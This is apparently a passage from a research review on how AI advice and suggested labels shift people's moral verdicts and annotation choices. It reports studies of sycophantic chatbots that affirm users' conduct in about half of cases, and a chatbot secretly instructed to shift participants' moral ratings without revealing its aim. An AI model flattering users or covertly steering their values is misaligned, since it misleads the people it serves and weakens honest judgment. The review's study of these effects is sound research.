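A more serious problem is that the participants answered these questions after giving their verdicts. Someone who rejected the push despite advice in favor of it might later misremember the advice as opposing it, and would then be excluded from the analysis. Excluding people who disagreed with their advice would make the effect look larger than it was.

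In the follow-up, the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from the two advice groups. The analysis included 681 people who had received advice to push and 588 who had received advice not to. If equal numbers had received each kind of advice and remembered it equally well, a gap that large would arise only about once in a hundred experiments.

### A null result on the bridge

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a similar experiment in Japan and added a control group that received no advice. GPT-4 wrote the recommendations, and eight students rated them so that Ikeda could choose equally persuasive ones for each side. Participants who received advice were told that it came from either ChatGPT or an expert in morality.

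Without advice, 50.5% of 111 people approved of diverting the trolley in the switch dilemma, and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger in the bridge dilemma. Advice from either source changed verdicts on the switch dilemma but had no detectable effect on the bridge dilemma (p = 0.31).

Krügel and colleagues found gaps in approval of 38 to 59 percentage points between people who received opposite advice. In Ikeda's study, the test statistic and the group sizes (about 113 people for each combination of advice source and direction) imply a gap of at most about 9 points, if overall approval stayed near 22.5%. Ikeda suggests that only the no-advice group revealed the difference between the two results, but an effect like Krügel and colleagues' would have been visible without that group.

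Several things could explain the disagreement. Ikeda proposes that logical advice does little to change a judgment based on strong negative emotion, and that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant to it. The wording of the recommendations also differed. Ikeda doesn't report excluding people who failed to recall the advice, though inattention alone would not explain why the same procedure influenced judgments on the switch dilemma. The no-advice figures come from a separate, earlier survey, so they give a less reliable estimate of p than a randomly assigned group would.

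In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 37% of participants reversed their judgment of the bridge dilemma after reading a model's counterargument, compared with 32% for the switch dilemma. No group received counterarguments from a person, so the result doesn't show that the AI source mattered. Participants had committed to a verdict before reading the counterargument, so the closest parallel in annotation is the MM-SCALE procedure, where annotators rate an action first and reconsider if the model's judgment differs.

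### Flattering advice about everyday conflicts

Most annotation projects deal with everyday situations, more like the salesperson at the door than a runaway trolley. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice on such conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy here means that a model affirms what its users did or believe, whether or not the affirmation is deserved.

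The cases came from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum behind the salesperson story, where people ask readers whether they were in the wrong. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined being the person who had posted one of four conflicts. Forum readers had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the participants didn't know this. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they were "in the right".

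In the first experiment, with 804 participants, the affirming reply raised this rating by about two points, or 62%. These figures imply that the average rose from about 3.3 to 5.3, crossing the scale's midpoint. In the second, with 801 participants, the increase was 43%. Participants who read the affirming reply were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

A warm, human-like tone did not significantly change these effects, and it did not matter whether the researchers attributed the reply to an AI system or to another person. As in the trolley experiments, the advice influenced people even when they knew it came from a machine.

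In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The affirming version raised their ratings by 25%, or about one point. The effect may have been smaller because people know far more about their own conflicts than about four short stories. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, according to an exploratory analysis in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

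These experiments again compare two opposite kinds of advice, with no neutral group. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot neither increased how much participants blamed the other person in a conflict nor reduced their willingness to take that person's perspective, compared with the neutral one.

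The two sets of results may be compatible. A person can blame someone else without believing that they themselves were in the right, since both parties can be at fault. Much of the gap that Cheng and colleagues found may also have come from the replies that agreed with the forum, which told people they were wrong. A three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues fits this second explanation. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than those whose chatbot challenged them, but not significantly more than those with a neutral chatbot.

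Sycophancy could bias the labels a model suggests in a hybrid pipeline, even though an annotator usually judges strangers and so isn't flattered by the suggestions herself. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of them. The models were replying to people who asked for advice, and they might judge more harshly when asked for a label. But if the leniency carried over, annotators who adopted the suggestions would bias the dataset towards excusing whoever tells the story.

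### Verdicts two weeks after a conversation

The experiments described so far measured verdicts shortly after the advice. For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated, from 1 to 9, the immorality of eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. After each rating they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again. The chatbot discussed the act in four of the conversations and made small talk, on topics such as cats and dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts again.

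The chatbot had instructions to lower the participant's rating if it was above 5, to raise it if it was below 5, and never to reveal this aim. The average rating of acts that participants had judged leniently rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation, and was 4.67 two weeks later. These figures come from only 26 people, because many participants had rated none of the discussed acts below 5. The average for acts that participants had judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts in the small-talk condition hardly changed.

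Teng and colleagues report that the effect grew over the two weeks, citing larger standardised effect sizes. However, ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those straight after the conversation, in either direction.

The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. To check for this drift, the researchers looked separately at small-talk acts with high and low first ratings. Neither group's ratings changed significantly between the first and second rounds, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the following two weeks, ratings of the harshly judged small-talk acts became significantly less harsh, while the ratings that the chatbot had already made less harsh held steady. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect lasted, but the gap between the two conditions narrowed rather than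 grew.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. The chatbot had a small effect on these ratings immediately after the conversation, but overall the effect had disappeared two weeks later. However, for acts the chatbot had presented as more serious, punishment ratings rose significantly above their starting level only at the follow-up. Teng and colleagues conclude that the influence did not reliably extend to punishment, which the chatbot's instructions didn't mention. Similarly, a suggested verdict might barely change an annotator's answers to other questions on the same form.

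Small talk is a weak comparison because five minutes of thinking about nepotism might change someone's rating even if the chatbot took no side. Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that nobody noticed the manipulation. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like the persuader.

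In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas alone and then, a week later, discuss each one with one of two versions of GPT-4o before judging it again. One version argued from moral rules and the other from the best overall outcome. The researchers used the pattern of answers to calculate separate scores for how strongly each person leaned towards rules and towards outcomes.

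Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rules score and 0.98 on the outcomes score. When participants judged the dilemmas alone two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The drop in the rules score among people who had talked to the rules-based chatbot was statistically significant, while the corresponding drop for outcomes was not.

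Lyu and colleagues interpret the lasting differences as a deep change in people's principles. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so the differences may partly reflect memory of their earlier answers or of the chatbot's arguments about those cases. However, a second experiment in the paper found effects on how people evaluated social and political policies, which memory of particular dilemmas would not explain.

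Lasting effects matter for any project that wants blind labels, because an annotator who has seen no suggestion for an item may still apply a standard she picked up from suggestions on other items. It is safer to collect blind labels from people who have not yet seen any of the model's output, or to have everyone complete the blind items first.

### From one dilemma to hundreds of items

The most obvious difference between these experiments and annotation is the number of cases. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisors in military ethics, notes that most evidence in this area comes from laboratory studies in which people face a single dilemma once. Krügel and colleagues' participants spent about five minutes on one vivid case, whereas an annotator may judge hundreds of routine items in a row, at perhaps a minute each.

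Repeated suggestions could strengthen or weaken the effect. An annotator who sees several foolish suggestions early may begin to distrust them all, while one who sees a long run of sensible ones may stop checking. Lyu and colleagues' 20 dilemmas come closest to an annotation batch, but their participants exchanged two or three messages with the chatbot about each one. A suggested label is more like the single sentence of advice, given without reasons, in Krügel and colleagues' follow-up, which produced values of a between 0.54 and 0.59.

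Routine items also tend to have an answer that most people would give unaided. The trolley experiments had conflicting results when a suggestion contradicted such an answer. Many of Krügel and colleagues' participants abandoned the usual verdict on the bridge dilemma. Ikeda's participants did not, although they followed advice on the switch dilemma, where opinion was evenly divided. If Ikeda's result is typical, suggestions mainly distort labels on contested items, but if Krügel and colleagues' result is typical, wrong suggestions can also distort labels on items that most annotators would otherwise agree on.

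Liu and Moore's *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* offers some support for the first possibility. In their study, people's willingness to act on an AI system's moral verdict depended partly on whether it fitted their existing beliefs. However, someone may be willing to act on a verdict without changing their own judgment.

Both of Krügel and colleagues' experiments used advice from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They note that by the time they wrote up the follow-up, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took sides. A hybrid pipeline removes that safeguard by instructing the model to label every item. The later experiments used models such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, but stronger models have since come out.

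Whether a stronger model would have more influence is hard to predict. Its arguments might be better, but in the follow-up the arguments made no measurable difference. Its reputation may matter more. Cheng and colleagues found that advice had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found that laypeople, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy considered GPT-4's advice on moral dilemmas about as useful as that of the *New York Times* ethics columnist. In a direct choice, 57% preferred GPT-4's. An annotator who shares that opinion has a reason to defer to a suggested label, and few people had that reason three weeks after ChatGPT's release.

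## Experiments on suggested labels in text and video annotation

Experiments on suggested labels are closer to real annotation projects than the advice experiments, but few of their items require a moral judgment. The most informative experiments also collect labels from people who haven't seen the suggestions, for comparison.

### From grammar to opinions

Computational linguists gave annotators machine-made labels, or "pre-annotations", long before large language models existed, mainly to save time. Many of the early tasks were grammatical, such as marking each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In their review of this work, Beck and colleagues write that Fort and Sagot saw such labels change how people annotated but measured no clear bias in the results (*Influence of pre-annotation on POS-tagged corpus development*, 2010). Rosset and colleagues (2013) came to a similar conclusion with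 eight annotators who marked names in text. Schulz and colleagues (2019) found no bias among experts in two specialist fields.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, by contrast, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) found a clear anchoring effect when annotators edited the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The edited annotations made parsers look more accurate than they were.

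Annotating opinions leaves more room for interpretation than annotating grammar, where detailed rules often let a careful annotator show that a suggested tag is wrong. In a study by Beck and colleagues, 21 students labelled German tweets as supporting the government's Covid-19 measures, rejecting them, mentioning them neutrally ("comment") or unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 tweets that four researchers had labelled. The last seven saw the same kind of suggestions in the first round, but in the second round the model also learned from each student's own answers.

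The acceptance rates from this study, discussed earlier, can't show how much the suggestions influenced the students. The control group makes an estimate possible, because all three groups labelled the same 60 tweets from the researchers' set:

| Group | Labels matching the researchers' | Fleiss' kappa among students |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 |
| Fixed model | 91% | 0.78 |
| Updated model | 83% | 0.65 |

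On these tweets, the suggestion matched the researchers' label in 97% of cases for the fixed model and 94% for the updated one. Seeing that label therefore raised the share of students who chose it from 71% to 91% with the fixed model and to 83% with the updated one. In the simple model of adoption, these increases correspond to a probability a of about 0.7 ((0.91 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71)) and about 0.4, respectively. The suggestions influenced the students considerably, even though the acceptance rates were stable.

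On these 60 tweets, the model's suggestions made the annotators' labels more accurate. But the model had been trained on these tweets, so its suggestions were almost always right. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time.

The students corrected many wrong suggestions. One tweet reported that Naomi Campbell had worn a protective suit on a trip. The software labelled the tweet as a comment on government measures, probably because it contained the word "measures". Students with the fixed model changed suggestions of "comment" to "unrelated" 99 times, and suggestions of "support" to "unrelated" or "comment" 101 times.

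These corrections don't show how many errors the students missed. The software's most common mistake was to label unrelated tweets as comments. On new tweets, the students who saw its suggestions used "comment" more often than the control group (41.5% against 34.6%) and "unrelated" less often (32.7% against 40.1%), as we would expect if they missed some of the errors.

With seven students per group, however, the difference could also be due to which students were in each group. In the first round, the two assisted groups had the same kind of suggestions, but their kappas were 0.76 and 0.62. That gap is as large as the one between the lower-scoring assisted group and the control group.

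### Policy experts and long interviews

Beck and colleagues studied novices partly because earlier research had found no measurable bias among experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four international policy experts on a task with few clear-cut answers, using hour-long interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first drew up a list of topics. Two worked unaided and produced a combined list of 27. The other two started from 22 topics written by GPT-4 and ended up with 12, mostly by grouping or deleting GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts firmly defended. A suggested list can therefore affect which categories people think of, as well as which one they choose.

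The experts then assigned the 20 topics to paragraphs in four new interviews. Two experts labelled each interview, one without seeing GPT-4's labels and one with them on the screen, and each expert labelled one interview each way. The average Cohen's kappa between the experts and GPT-4 was 0.44 when the experts didn't see its labels and 0.72 when they did.

The size of the increase varied widely. One expert's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.29 to 0.84, while another's rose only from 0.60 to 0.62. Attitudes toward AI may explain some of this variation. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators of emission tables who viewed AI more negatively corrected its labels more often.

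Choi and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, but they treated 176 paragraphs per condition as separate observations, although paragraphs labelled by the same person are not independent. A paired test on the four experts' overall values gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the evidence that other experts would react the same way is much weaker than the published test implies.

The experts also worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words per minute compared with 96 without them, excluding one expert who was interrupted. Choi and colleagues link the faster work to greater agreement with GPT-4, but the expert whose agreement hardly changed had the largest gain in speed, from 87 to 330 words per minute. The interview that this expert labelled with suggestions may have been easier, or the expert may have used the labels to find the relevant passages and then judged them independently.

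### Five annotators per quote, with and without GPT-4

Schroeder and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The material came from recorded group conversations in New York, where residents had talked about Covid-19 and how they decided whether to get vaccinated, and in Boston, where residents had talked about problems in their communities before a mayoral election. Local partners had drawn up the themes used as labels, 20 for New York and 41 for Boston.

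The researchers selected 200 quotes from each city, and annotators ticked every label that applied. Each annotator took part in only one condition and normally labelled 20 quotes, so that five people labelled each quote in each condition. For the New York quotes, there were four main conditions:

| Condition | What annotators saw |
|---|---|
| Control | The quote and the list of labels |
| Plain suggestions | Also the line "Suggested tags:" with GPT-4's labels |
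| Disclosed suggestions | The same labels after "Suggested tags from AI:" |
| Pre-highlighted suggestions | GPT-4's labels highlighted among the answer options |

The researchers also tested plain suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1 70B, on the New York quotes. For Boston, they ran only a control and plain suggestions from GPT-4.

One suggested label fit the quote only loosely. A New York speaker praised a place called Phipps for its activities for children and added that "you get jobs". The model suggested "employers", which the instructions define as a mention of someone's workplace as a factor in a health decision. The quote mentions jobs but no health decision, so an annotator could see why the model suggested the label and still reject it.

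### How many suggested labels the majority chose

To measure influence, Schroeder and colleagues calculated how many of the model's labels the annotators had also chosen. For each quote:

overlap = number of suggested labels that enough annotators ticked / number of suggested labels

"Enough" meant at least three, four or all five of the annotators. If GPT-4 suggested two labels and three of the five annotators ticked one of them, the overlap for that quote would be 50% at the three-vote threshold and 0% at four. The researchers averaged the overlap across all quotes with at least one suggestion. In the control condition, they compared the blind labels with GPT-4's suggestions for the same quotes.

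| Votes required | Overlap without suggestions | Overlap with GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Each range covers the three ways of displaying the suggestions. At the usual threshold of three votes, majorities of annotators who saw no suggestions chose fewer than half of GPT-4's labels, while majorities of those who saw them chose more than four in five. Disclosing that the suggestions came from an AI made no large difference, since the overlap with GPT-4's labels was at least 81% in all three conditions.

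Pre-highlighting raised full consensus to 38%, compared with 8% in the control condition. Schroeder and colleagues also describe these labels as "pre-filled". If the boxes were already ticked, some of the consensus may have come from annotators who left them unchanged.

The overlap measure ignores labels that people added themselves, so it reflects how many suggestions they adopted, not how similar the complete sets of labels were. For example, an annotator who ticked every box would overlap perfectly with any model.

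The overlap figures for three, four and five votes also give a range for how often individual annotators ticked a suggested label, because that share equals the average overlap across all thresholds from one vote to five. Schroeder and colleagues give no figures for one or two votes, but both must lie between the three-vote figure and 100%. Blind annotators therefore ticked between 30% and 54% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested, and assisted annotators ticked between 65% and 78%.

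Individual annotators thus left out more than a fifth of the suggested labels. In the simple model, the probability of adopting a suggested label was somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. This range is wide, but it excludes both no influence and blind acceptance.

Llama's suggestions overlapped less with the labels of annotators who saw them: 65% at three votes, 53% at four and 30% at five.

### From 4 occurrences to 19

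The suggestions changed how common some themes appeared to be. The label "basing decisions on data" was for speakers who mentioned data, research or evidence when discussing getting vaccinated. By majority vote, annotators who saw no suggestions gave it to four of the New York quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's plain suggestions gave it to 19. This moved the label from the rarest of three personal motivations for health decisions to joint second. Someone using the assisted labels would conclude that evidence mattered much more in these decisions.

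The same labels made GPT-4 look more accurate. The researchers calculated its F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that people confirmed with the share of people's labels that the model found. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the majority labels of annotators who hadn't seen its suggestions, and 0.79 against those of annotators who had. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison, using annotators who had seen Llama's suggestions. The models' answers were the same in both cases. The arithmetic is explained in a later section.

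For "basing decisions on data", GPT-4's F1 score was 0.36 against the four blind labels and 0.81 against the 19 assisted ones. Both scores fit if GPT-4 suggested the label for 18 quotes, including all four that blind majorities had chosen. Assisted majorities would then have accepted 15 of the 18 suggestions and added the label to four other quotes. An appendix table lists only 12 suggestions from GPT-4, but with 12 suggestions the assisted score could not have been higher than 0.77.

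The effect differed between labels. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 when annotators saw its suggestions. For discussion of life after the pandemic, the score was 0.81 with or without suggestions. Annotators working without suggestions had already often chosen that label where GPT-4 did, so the suggestions could change less.

### Whether the assisted labels were worse

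A large shift in the labels doesn't prove that the new ones are worse, because a blind annotator with 20 boxes to consider can easily overlook a label that she would accept if someone pointed it out. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset of personal attributes that speakers reveal in text, offers evidence of such omissions. On a set of items chosen for their disagreements, an expert confirmed more than 90% of the original human labels for eight of the nine attributes. But for many attributes, the original annotators had found only about half of the cases. In several instances a language model found what they had missed, such as the relevance of "vegetarian" to a remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

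Some of the 15 extra labels in the New York data may be corrections of this kind. Schroeder and colleagues compared the crowd with GPT-4, not with experts, although community workers had already labelled quotes from the conversations. The two models agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the blind majorities, possibly because the models understood some themes differently from the crowdworkers. If so, annotators who accept a suggestion may also be adopting the model's definition of the theme.

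The annotators liked the suggestions, giving them an average rating of 1.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 for helpfulness and accuracy. In all the assisted New York conditions, annotators reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task than those in the control condition.

Annotators failed 11.6% of the built-in test questions overall, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers nearly everyone had agreed on in an earlier trial, so the questions could reveal inattention but not whether suggestions influenced annotators on harder quotes. Because annotators became more confident without a measurable gain in understanding, their own assessment is a poor guide to whether suggestions helped.

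### Time and the number of annotators

Annotators took longer with suggestions than without them. They spent an average of 54 seconds per New York quote without suggestions, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, and 91 seconds with Llama's. On the Boston quotes, the average was 72 seconds without suggestions and 84 with them. Some of the increase may come from an extra question that asked annotators in the assisted conditions to rate the suggestions.

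Reading the suggestions also takes time. In *TIDE* (2023), annotators judged whether online comments were toxic, and some saw highlighted words with background information about social identities. Annotators took 46 to 60 seconds per comment with this help and 33 seconds without it. Suggestions may have saved time for Choi and colleagues' experts because they had to search through long transcripts, whereas the New York quotes were only a few sentences long.

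Schroeder and colleagues report 410 annotators and "over 7,000" annotations in the preprint of their paper, but 350 annotators and 7,000 annotations in the version for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

The lower figures match the design exactly. There were seven groups, five for New York and two for Boston, and each needed five annotations for each of 200 quotes. That makes 7,000 annotations, or 350 people labelling 20 quotes each. The preprint mentions that some people labelled fewer than 20 quotes after tasks were reassigned, and that some quotes had more than five annotators. Replacements and extra annotators could account for the other 60 people, but neither version explains the difference. It has little bearing on the main results, because the researchers used five judgments per quote to calculate majorities.

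### Crimes and accidents on video

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked eighteen volunteers to divide videos into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. An abnormal event was anything "criminal, accidental, or catastrophic". The task was ambiguous, so volunteers could disagree about where an event began as well as about what it was.

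Each volunteer annotated five videos with suggested segments and five without, and half the volunteers started with the suggestions. The software produced the suggestions by grouping similar frames. Annotators had to copy a suggestion into their own workspace to use it, but the average time per video still fell from 190 seconds without suggestions to 146 seconds with them.

Annotators with suggestions also agreed more with each other. Agreement, measured by adjusted mutual information, was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without. This measure is 1 when two people divide a video identically and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

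Gutiérrez and colleagues checked whether the suggestions had distorted the labels by comparing each person's annotations with a consensus of the six people who had annotated the same video. The match was about 0.64 in both conditions, which they first took as evidence that the suggestions did not distort people's judgment. But three of the six people had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions shifted those three people's labels in the same direction, they would also shift the consensus, and the assisted annotators would still seem to match it well. Comparing the annotations with a consensus of only the three unassisted people would have been a better test.

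Another result does suggest that annotators shifted towards the software's segments. The researchers measured how visually similar the frames within each segment were, using the same type of image model that had produced the suggestions. The score rose from 0.28 without suggestions to 0.41 with them. The researchers interpret this as less random variation between annotators, but anchoring on the software's segments would also raise the score.

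Gutiérrez and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They call the experiment a pilot study and conclude that the suggestions mainly standardised the boundaries between segments. They observed no large overall shift away from the human consensus.

### Hate speech and the limits of agreement

Labelling hate speech is closer to moral annotation, because calling a message hateful usually means condemning it. For *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of images paired with text, in which harmless words and a harmless picture can be hateful together. Annotators saw a model's labels and explanations for the text alone and for the image alone, then labelled the pair themselves. They saw no suggested label for the pair, so the model's influence was less direct than that of a label such as "Suggested: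 wrong".

To check for anchoring, Sun and colleagues had the same annotators label 500 new pairs without hints. Fleiss' kappa was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints, and the researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible effect.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because kappa measures how often annotators agree, not which label they choose. Suppose two out of three annotators would label each of 100 pairs hateful without hints, and two out of three would label each pair harmless with hints. Agreement would be the same, but the majority label would have changed on every pair. The annotators also labelled different pairs in the two conditions, and may have kept applying what they had learned from earlier hints.

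Sun and colleagues also report that kappa reached 0.94 in both conditions after filtering. But the filter removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed, so high agreement on the rest was to be expected. In the main dataset, it removed 2,593 of 8,438 pairs.

The researchers also removed 276 pairs on which the annotators' consensus did not match the intended label. Models had written many of the captions to convey a particular meaning. Even without any anchoring, the final dataset would therefore overstate how often people's judgments match the intended labels.

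*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes a similar comparison for sentiment and emotion. Two annotators first reviewed a model's labels for 40 pieces of text, agreeing with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. They then assigned labels without seeing the model's. Agreement fell only slightly, while the work took about 50% longer. This is some evidence that the model's labels did not strongly influence the annotators, but there were only two of them, and both had seen the model's labels in the first phase.

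### Which of these tasks are moral

A task can be subjective without being moral. Annotators who decide whether a New York speaker based a decision on data are judging what that person meant, and the speaker could in principle tell them. Deciding whether the householder was wrong to close the door on the salesperson requires a judgment about how people should behave, and annotators can disagree about that even when they understand the story in the same way.

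| Study | What people labelled | Moral or only subjective | Comparison without suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Opinions about Covid-19 measures | Subjective: annotators identify the writer's view | Separate group, same 60 tweets |
| Choi and colleagues | Topics in policy interviews | Subjective | Other experts on the same interviews |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Themes in conversations | Subjective | Separate annotators, same quotes |
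| Gutiérrez and colleagues | Video segments, normal or abnormal | Mostly subjective: crimes count as abnormal, but so do accidents | Other annotators on the same videos |
| Sun and colleagues | Types of hate speech | Morally loaded, but based on a set of categories | Same annotators, different items |
| Islam and Goldwasser | Moral foundations and roles in tweets | Moral categories, not verdicts | None |

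No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to label moral cases with or without a suggested verdict, so the studies with the best comparisons are not about morality. Such an experiment could adapt the format of *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (2023), in which crowdworkers judged whether tweets were hateful after seeing the tweet alone, with an explanation written by a person, or with one written by ChatGPT.

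Suggested labels could influence moral verdicts less than they influenced annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Those annotators had to apply an unfamiliar list of themes, and a suggestion could help them understand what a label meant. Most people already know what "wrong" means, and many already have a view on how to treat a stranger at the door. But the options in Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiments were just as easy to understand, and the advice still had a large effect. The results for New York are probably a better guide to labels such as "sanctity/degradation", which annotators also have to learn from instructions, than to simple verdicts of right and wrong.

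## Why reviewers accept suggestions

Suggestions changed people's answers in most of the experiments described so far, but few of those experiments tested why. The cause matters for anyone running an annotation project. If reviewers accept labels to save effort, a better annotation form might help, but if a good argument has convinced them, there may be no problem to solve.

Seven explanations are plausible, and several could apply to the same reviewer at once.

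| Explanation | Why the reviewer accepts | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | She starts from the suggestion and stops at the first answer she can live with | Ratings end up between the suggestion and her blind rating |
| Selective recall | The label brings to mind reasons that support it | Her own reasons favour the suggested label, even without a rationale |
| Saving effort | Accepting takes less work | She accepts more when rejecting requires extra steps |
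| Trust in the source | She thinks the system knows better | People who think well of AI accept more |
| Conformity | She doesn't want to stand out, or takes agreement as evidence | Influence grows when several sources agree or others can see her answer |
| Relief | The suggestion spares her a painful choice | Influence is strongest on hard cases, and almost any advice will do |
| Persuasion | The rationale convinces her | Good arguments have more influence than bad ones or none |

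### Anchors and selective recall

Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring fits rating scales best. Suppose a reviewer would rate the householder's rudeness at 3 out of 10 without seeing a suggestion, and the model suggests 8. If she starts at 8 and moves down until she reaches a rating she can accept, she might stop at 5.

The same account predicts that a suggestion will have less influence on reviewers who have already given a rating, because they start from their own number. In their review of research on advice, Krügel and colleagues note that people who make an estimate before receiving advice tend to stay too close to their own estimate. Adjustment also takes time, so hurried reviewers should adjust less. *Bias in the Loop* cites a study by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people anchored more on an AI system's suggestions when they had less time.

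Selective recall can also affect a choice between two verdicts. A reviewer who reads "Suggested: wrong" may look for something wrong with closing the door, and think of the salesperson who never got to speak. If she reads "Suggested: not wrong", she may think instead of the householder's right to be left in peace. Either way, she comes up with good reasons for the suggested label herself.

A project could test for selective recall by asking reviewers to write down their reasons without showing them a rationale. If it occurs, those reasons should lean towards the suggested label, even among reviewers who reject it. None of the annotation experiments described so far included this test.

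### The same problem in survey research

Survey organisations faced a similar problem long before language models. One coder might sort people's descriptions of their jobs into categories, and a second would check the codes. Survey researchers call this dependent verification when the checker can see the original code. A hybrid pipeline works the same way, with a model as the first coder.

Checkers who see the original answer miss many errors. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports that control coders missed at least half of the errors in experiments. In a similar task with lists of housing units, checkers added only 81% of the units missing from the original list.

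If a model mislabels 10% of items and reviewers miss half of those errors, 5% of the final labels will be wrong, even if reviewers never change a correct label. Survey researchers can avoid this with independent verification, in which the second person never sees the first answer. Lyberg and colleagues note that this method catches more errors but is more expensive, harder to organise and not error-free.

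*Bias in the Loop* takes four psychological principles from this work and applies them to AI suggestions:

- People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without examining it thoroughly.
- They use shortcuts instead of assessing each case. For example, they may judge a system by its first few suggestions.
- Liking, familiarity or trust in a source can outweigh their reasoning about the case.
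- They expect suggestions to follow some logic, so they rely on them even when they contain errors.

The researchers tested predictions about effort, first impressions and trust. They did not test whether annotators expected the system to be logical, because they could not observe what annotators assumed about it. That expectation could matter in moral annotation, where someone who finds the label "sanctity/degradation" odd may suppose the model detected something she missed.

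### An experiment with emissions tables

In the experiment, 2,784 US crowdworkers checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each of ten screens, they saw a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand to control which ones contained errors.

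They randomly varied three features of the task:

- Some participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as incorrect.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the participants were offered a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 payment, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

The results cover the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Accepting a wrong suggestion counted as undercorrection, and rejecting a right one as overcorrection.

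Participants who had to supply the correct value accepted more wrong suggestions, as the effort explanation predicts, but they also accepted more right ones. The researchers describe this as a weak tendency to reduce work. These participants were slightly more accurate in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task.

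Saving effort may not be the whole explanation. A participant who has to find the correct value looks at the table again and may discover that the suggestion was right. This would reduce overcorrection, but it wouldn't explain why participants accepted more wrong suggestions. In a moral annotation project, asking for a written reason with every rejection would also make disagreement more work, just as Islam and Goldwasser's requirement to relabel rejected tweets did.

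Early errors had no clear effect on later answers. Participants may have judged each suggestion separately, already had firm views of AI, or missed the early errors. The paper doesn't mention any feedback after each table, so someone who missed the errors had no reason to trust the system less.

The bonus had no clear effect either, which counts somewhat against laziness as the main cause. But the bonus was small, and most people could not expect to win it. The researchers suggest that participants were already trying hard and that the difficulty of the task limited their accuracy.

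### Trust and the advantage of saying no

Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for the other variables.

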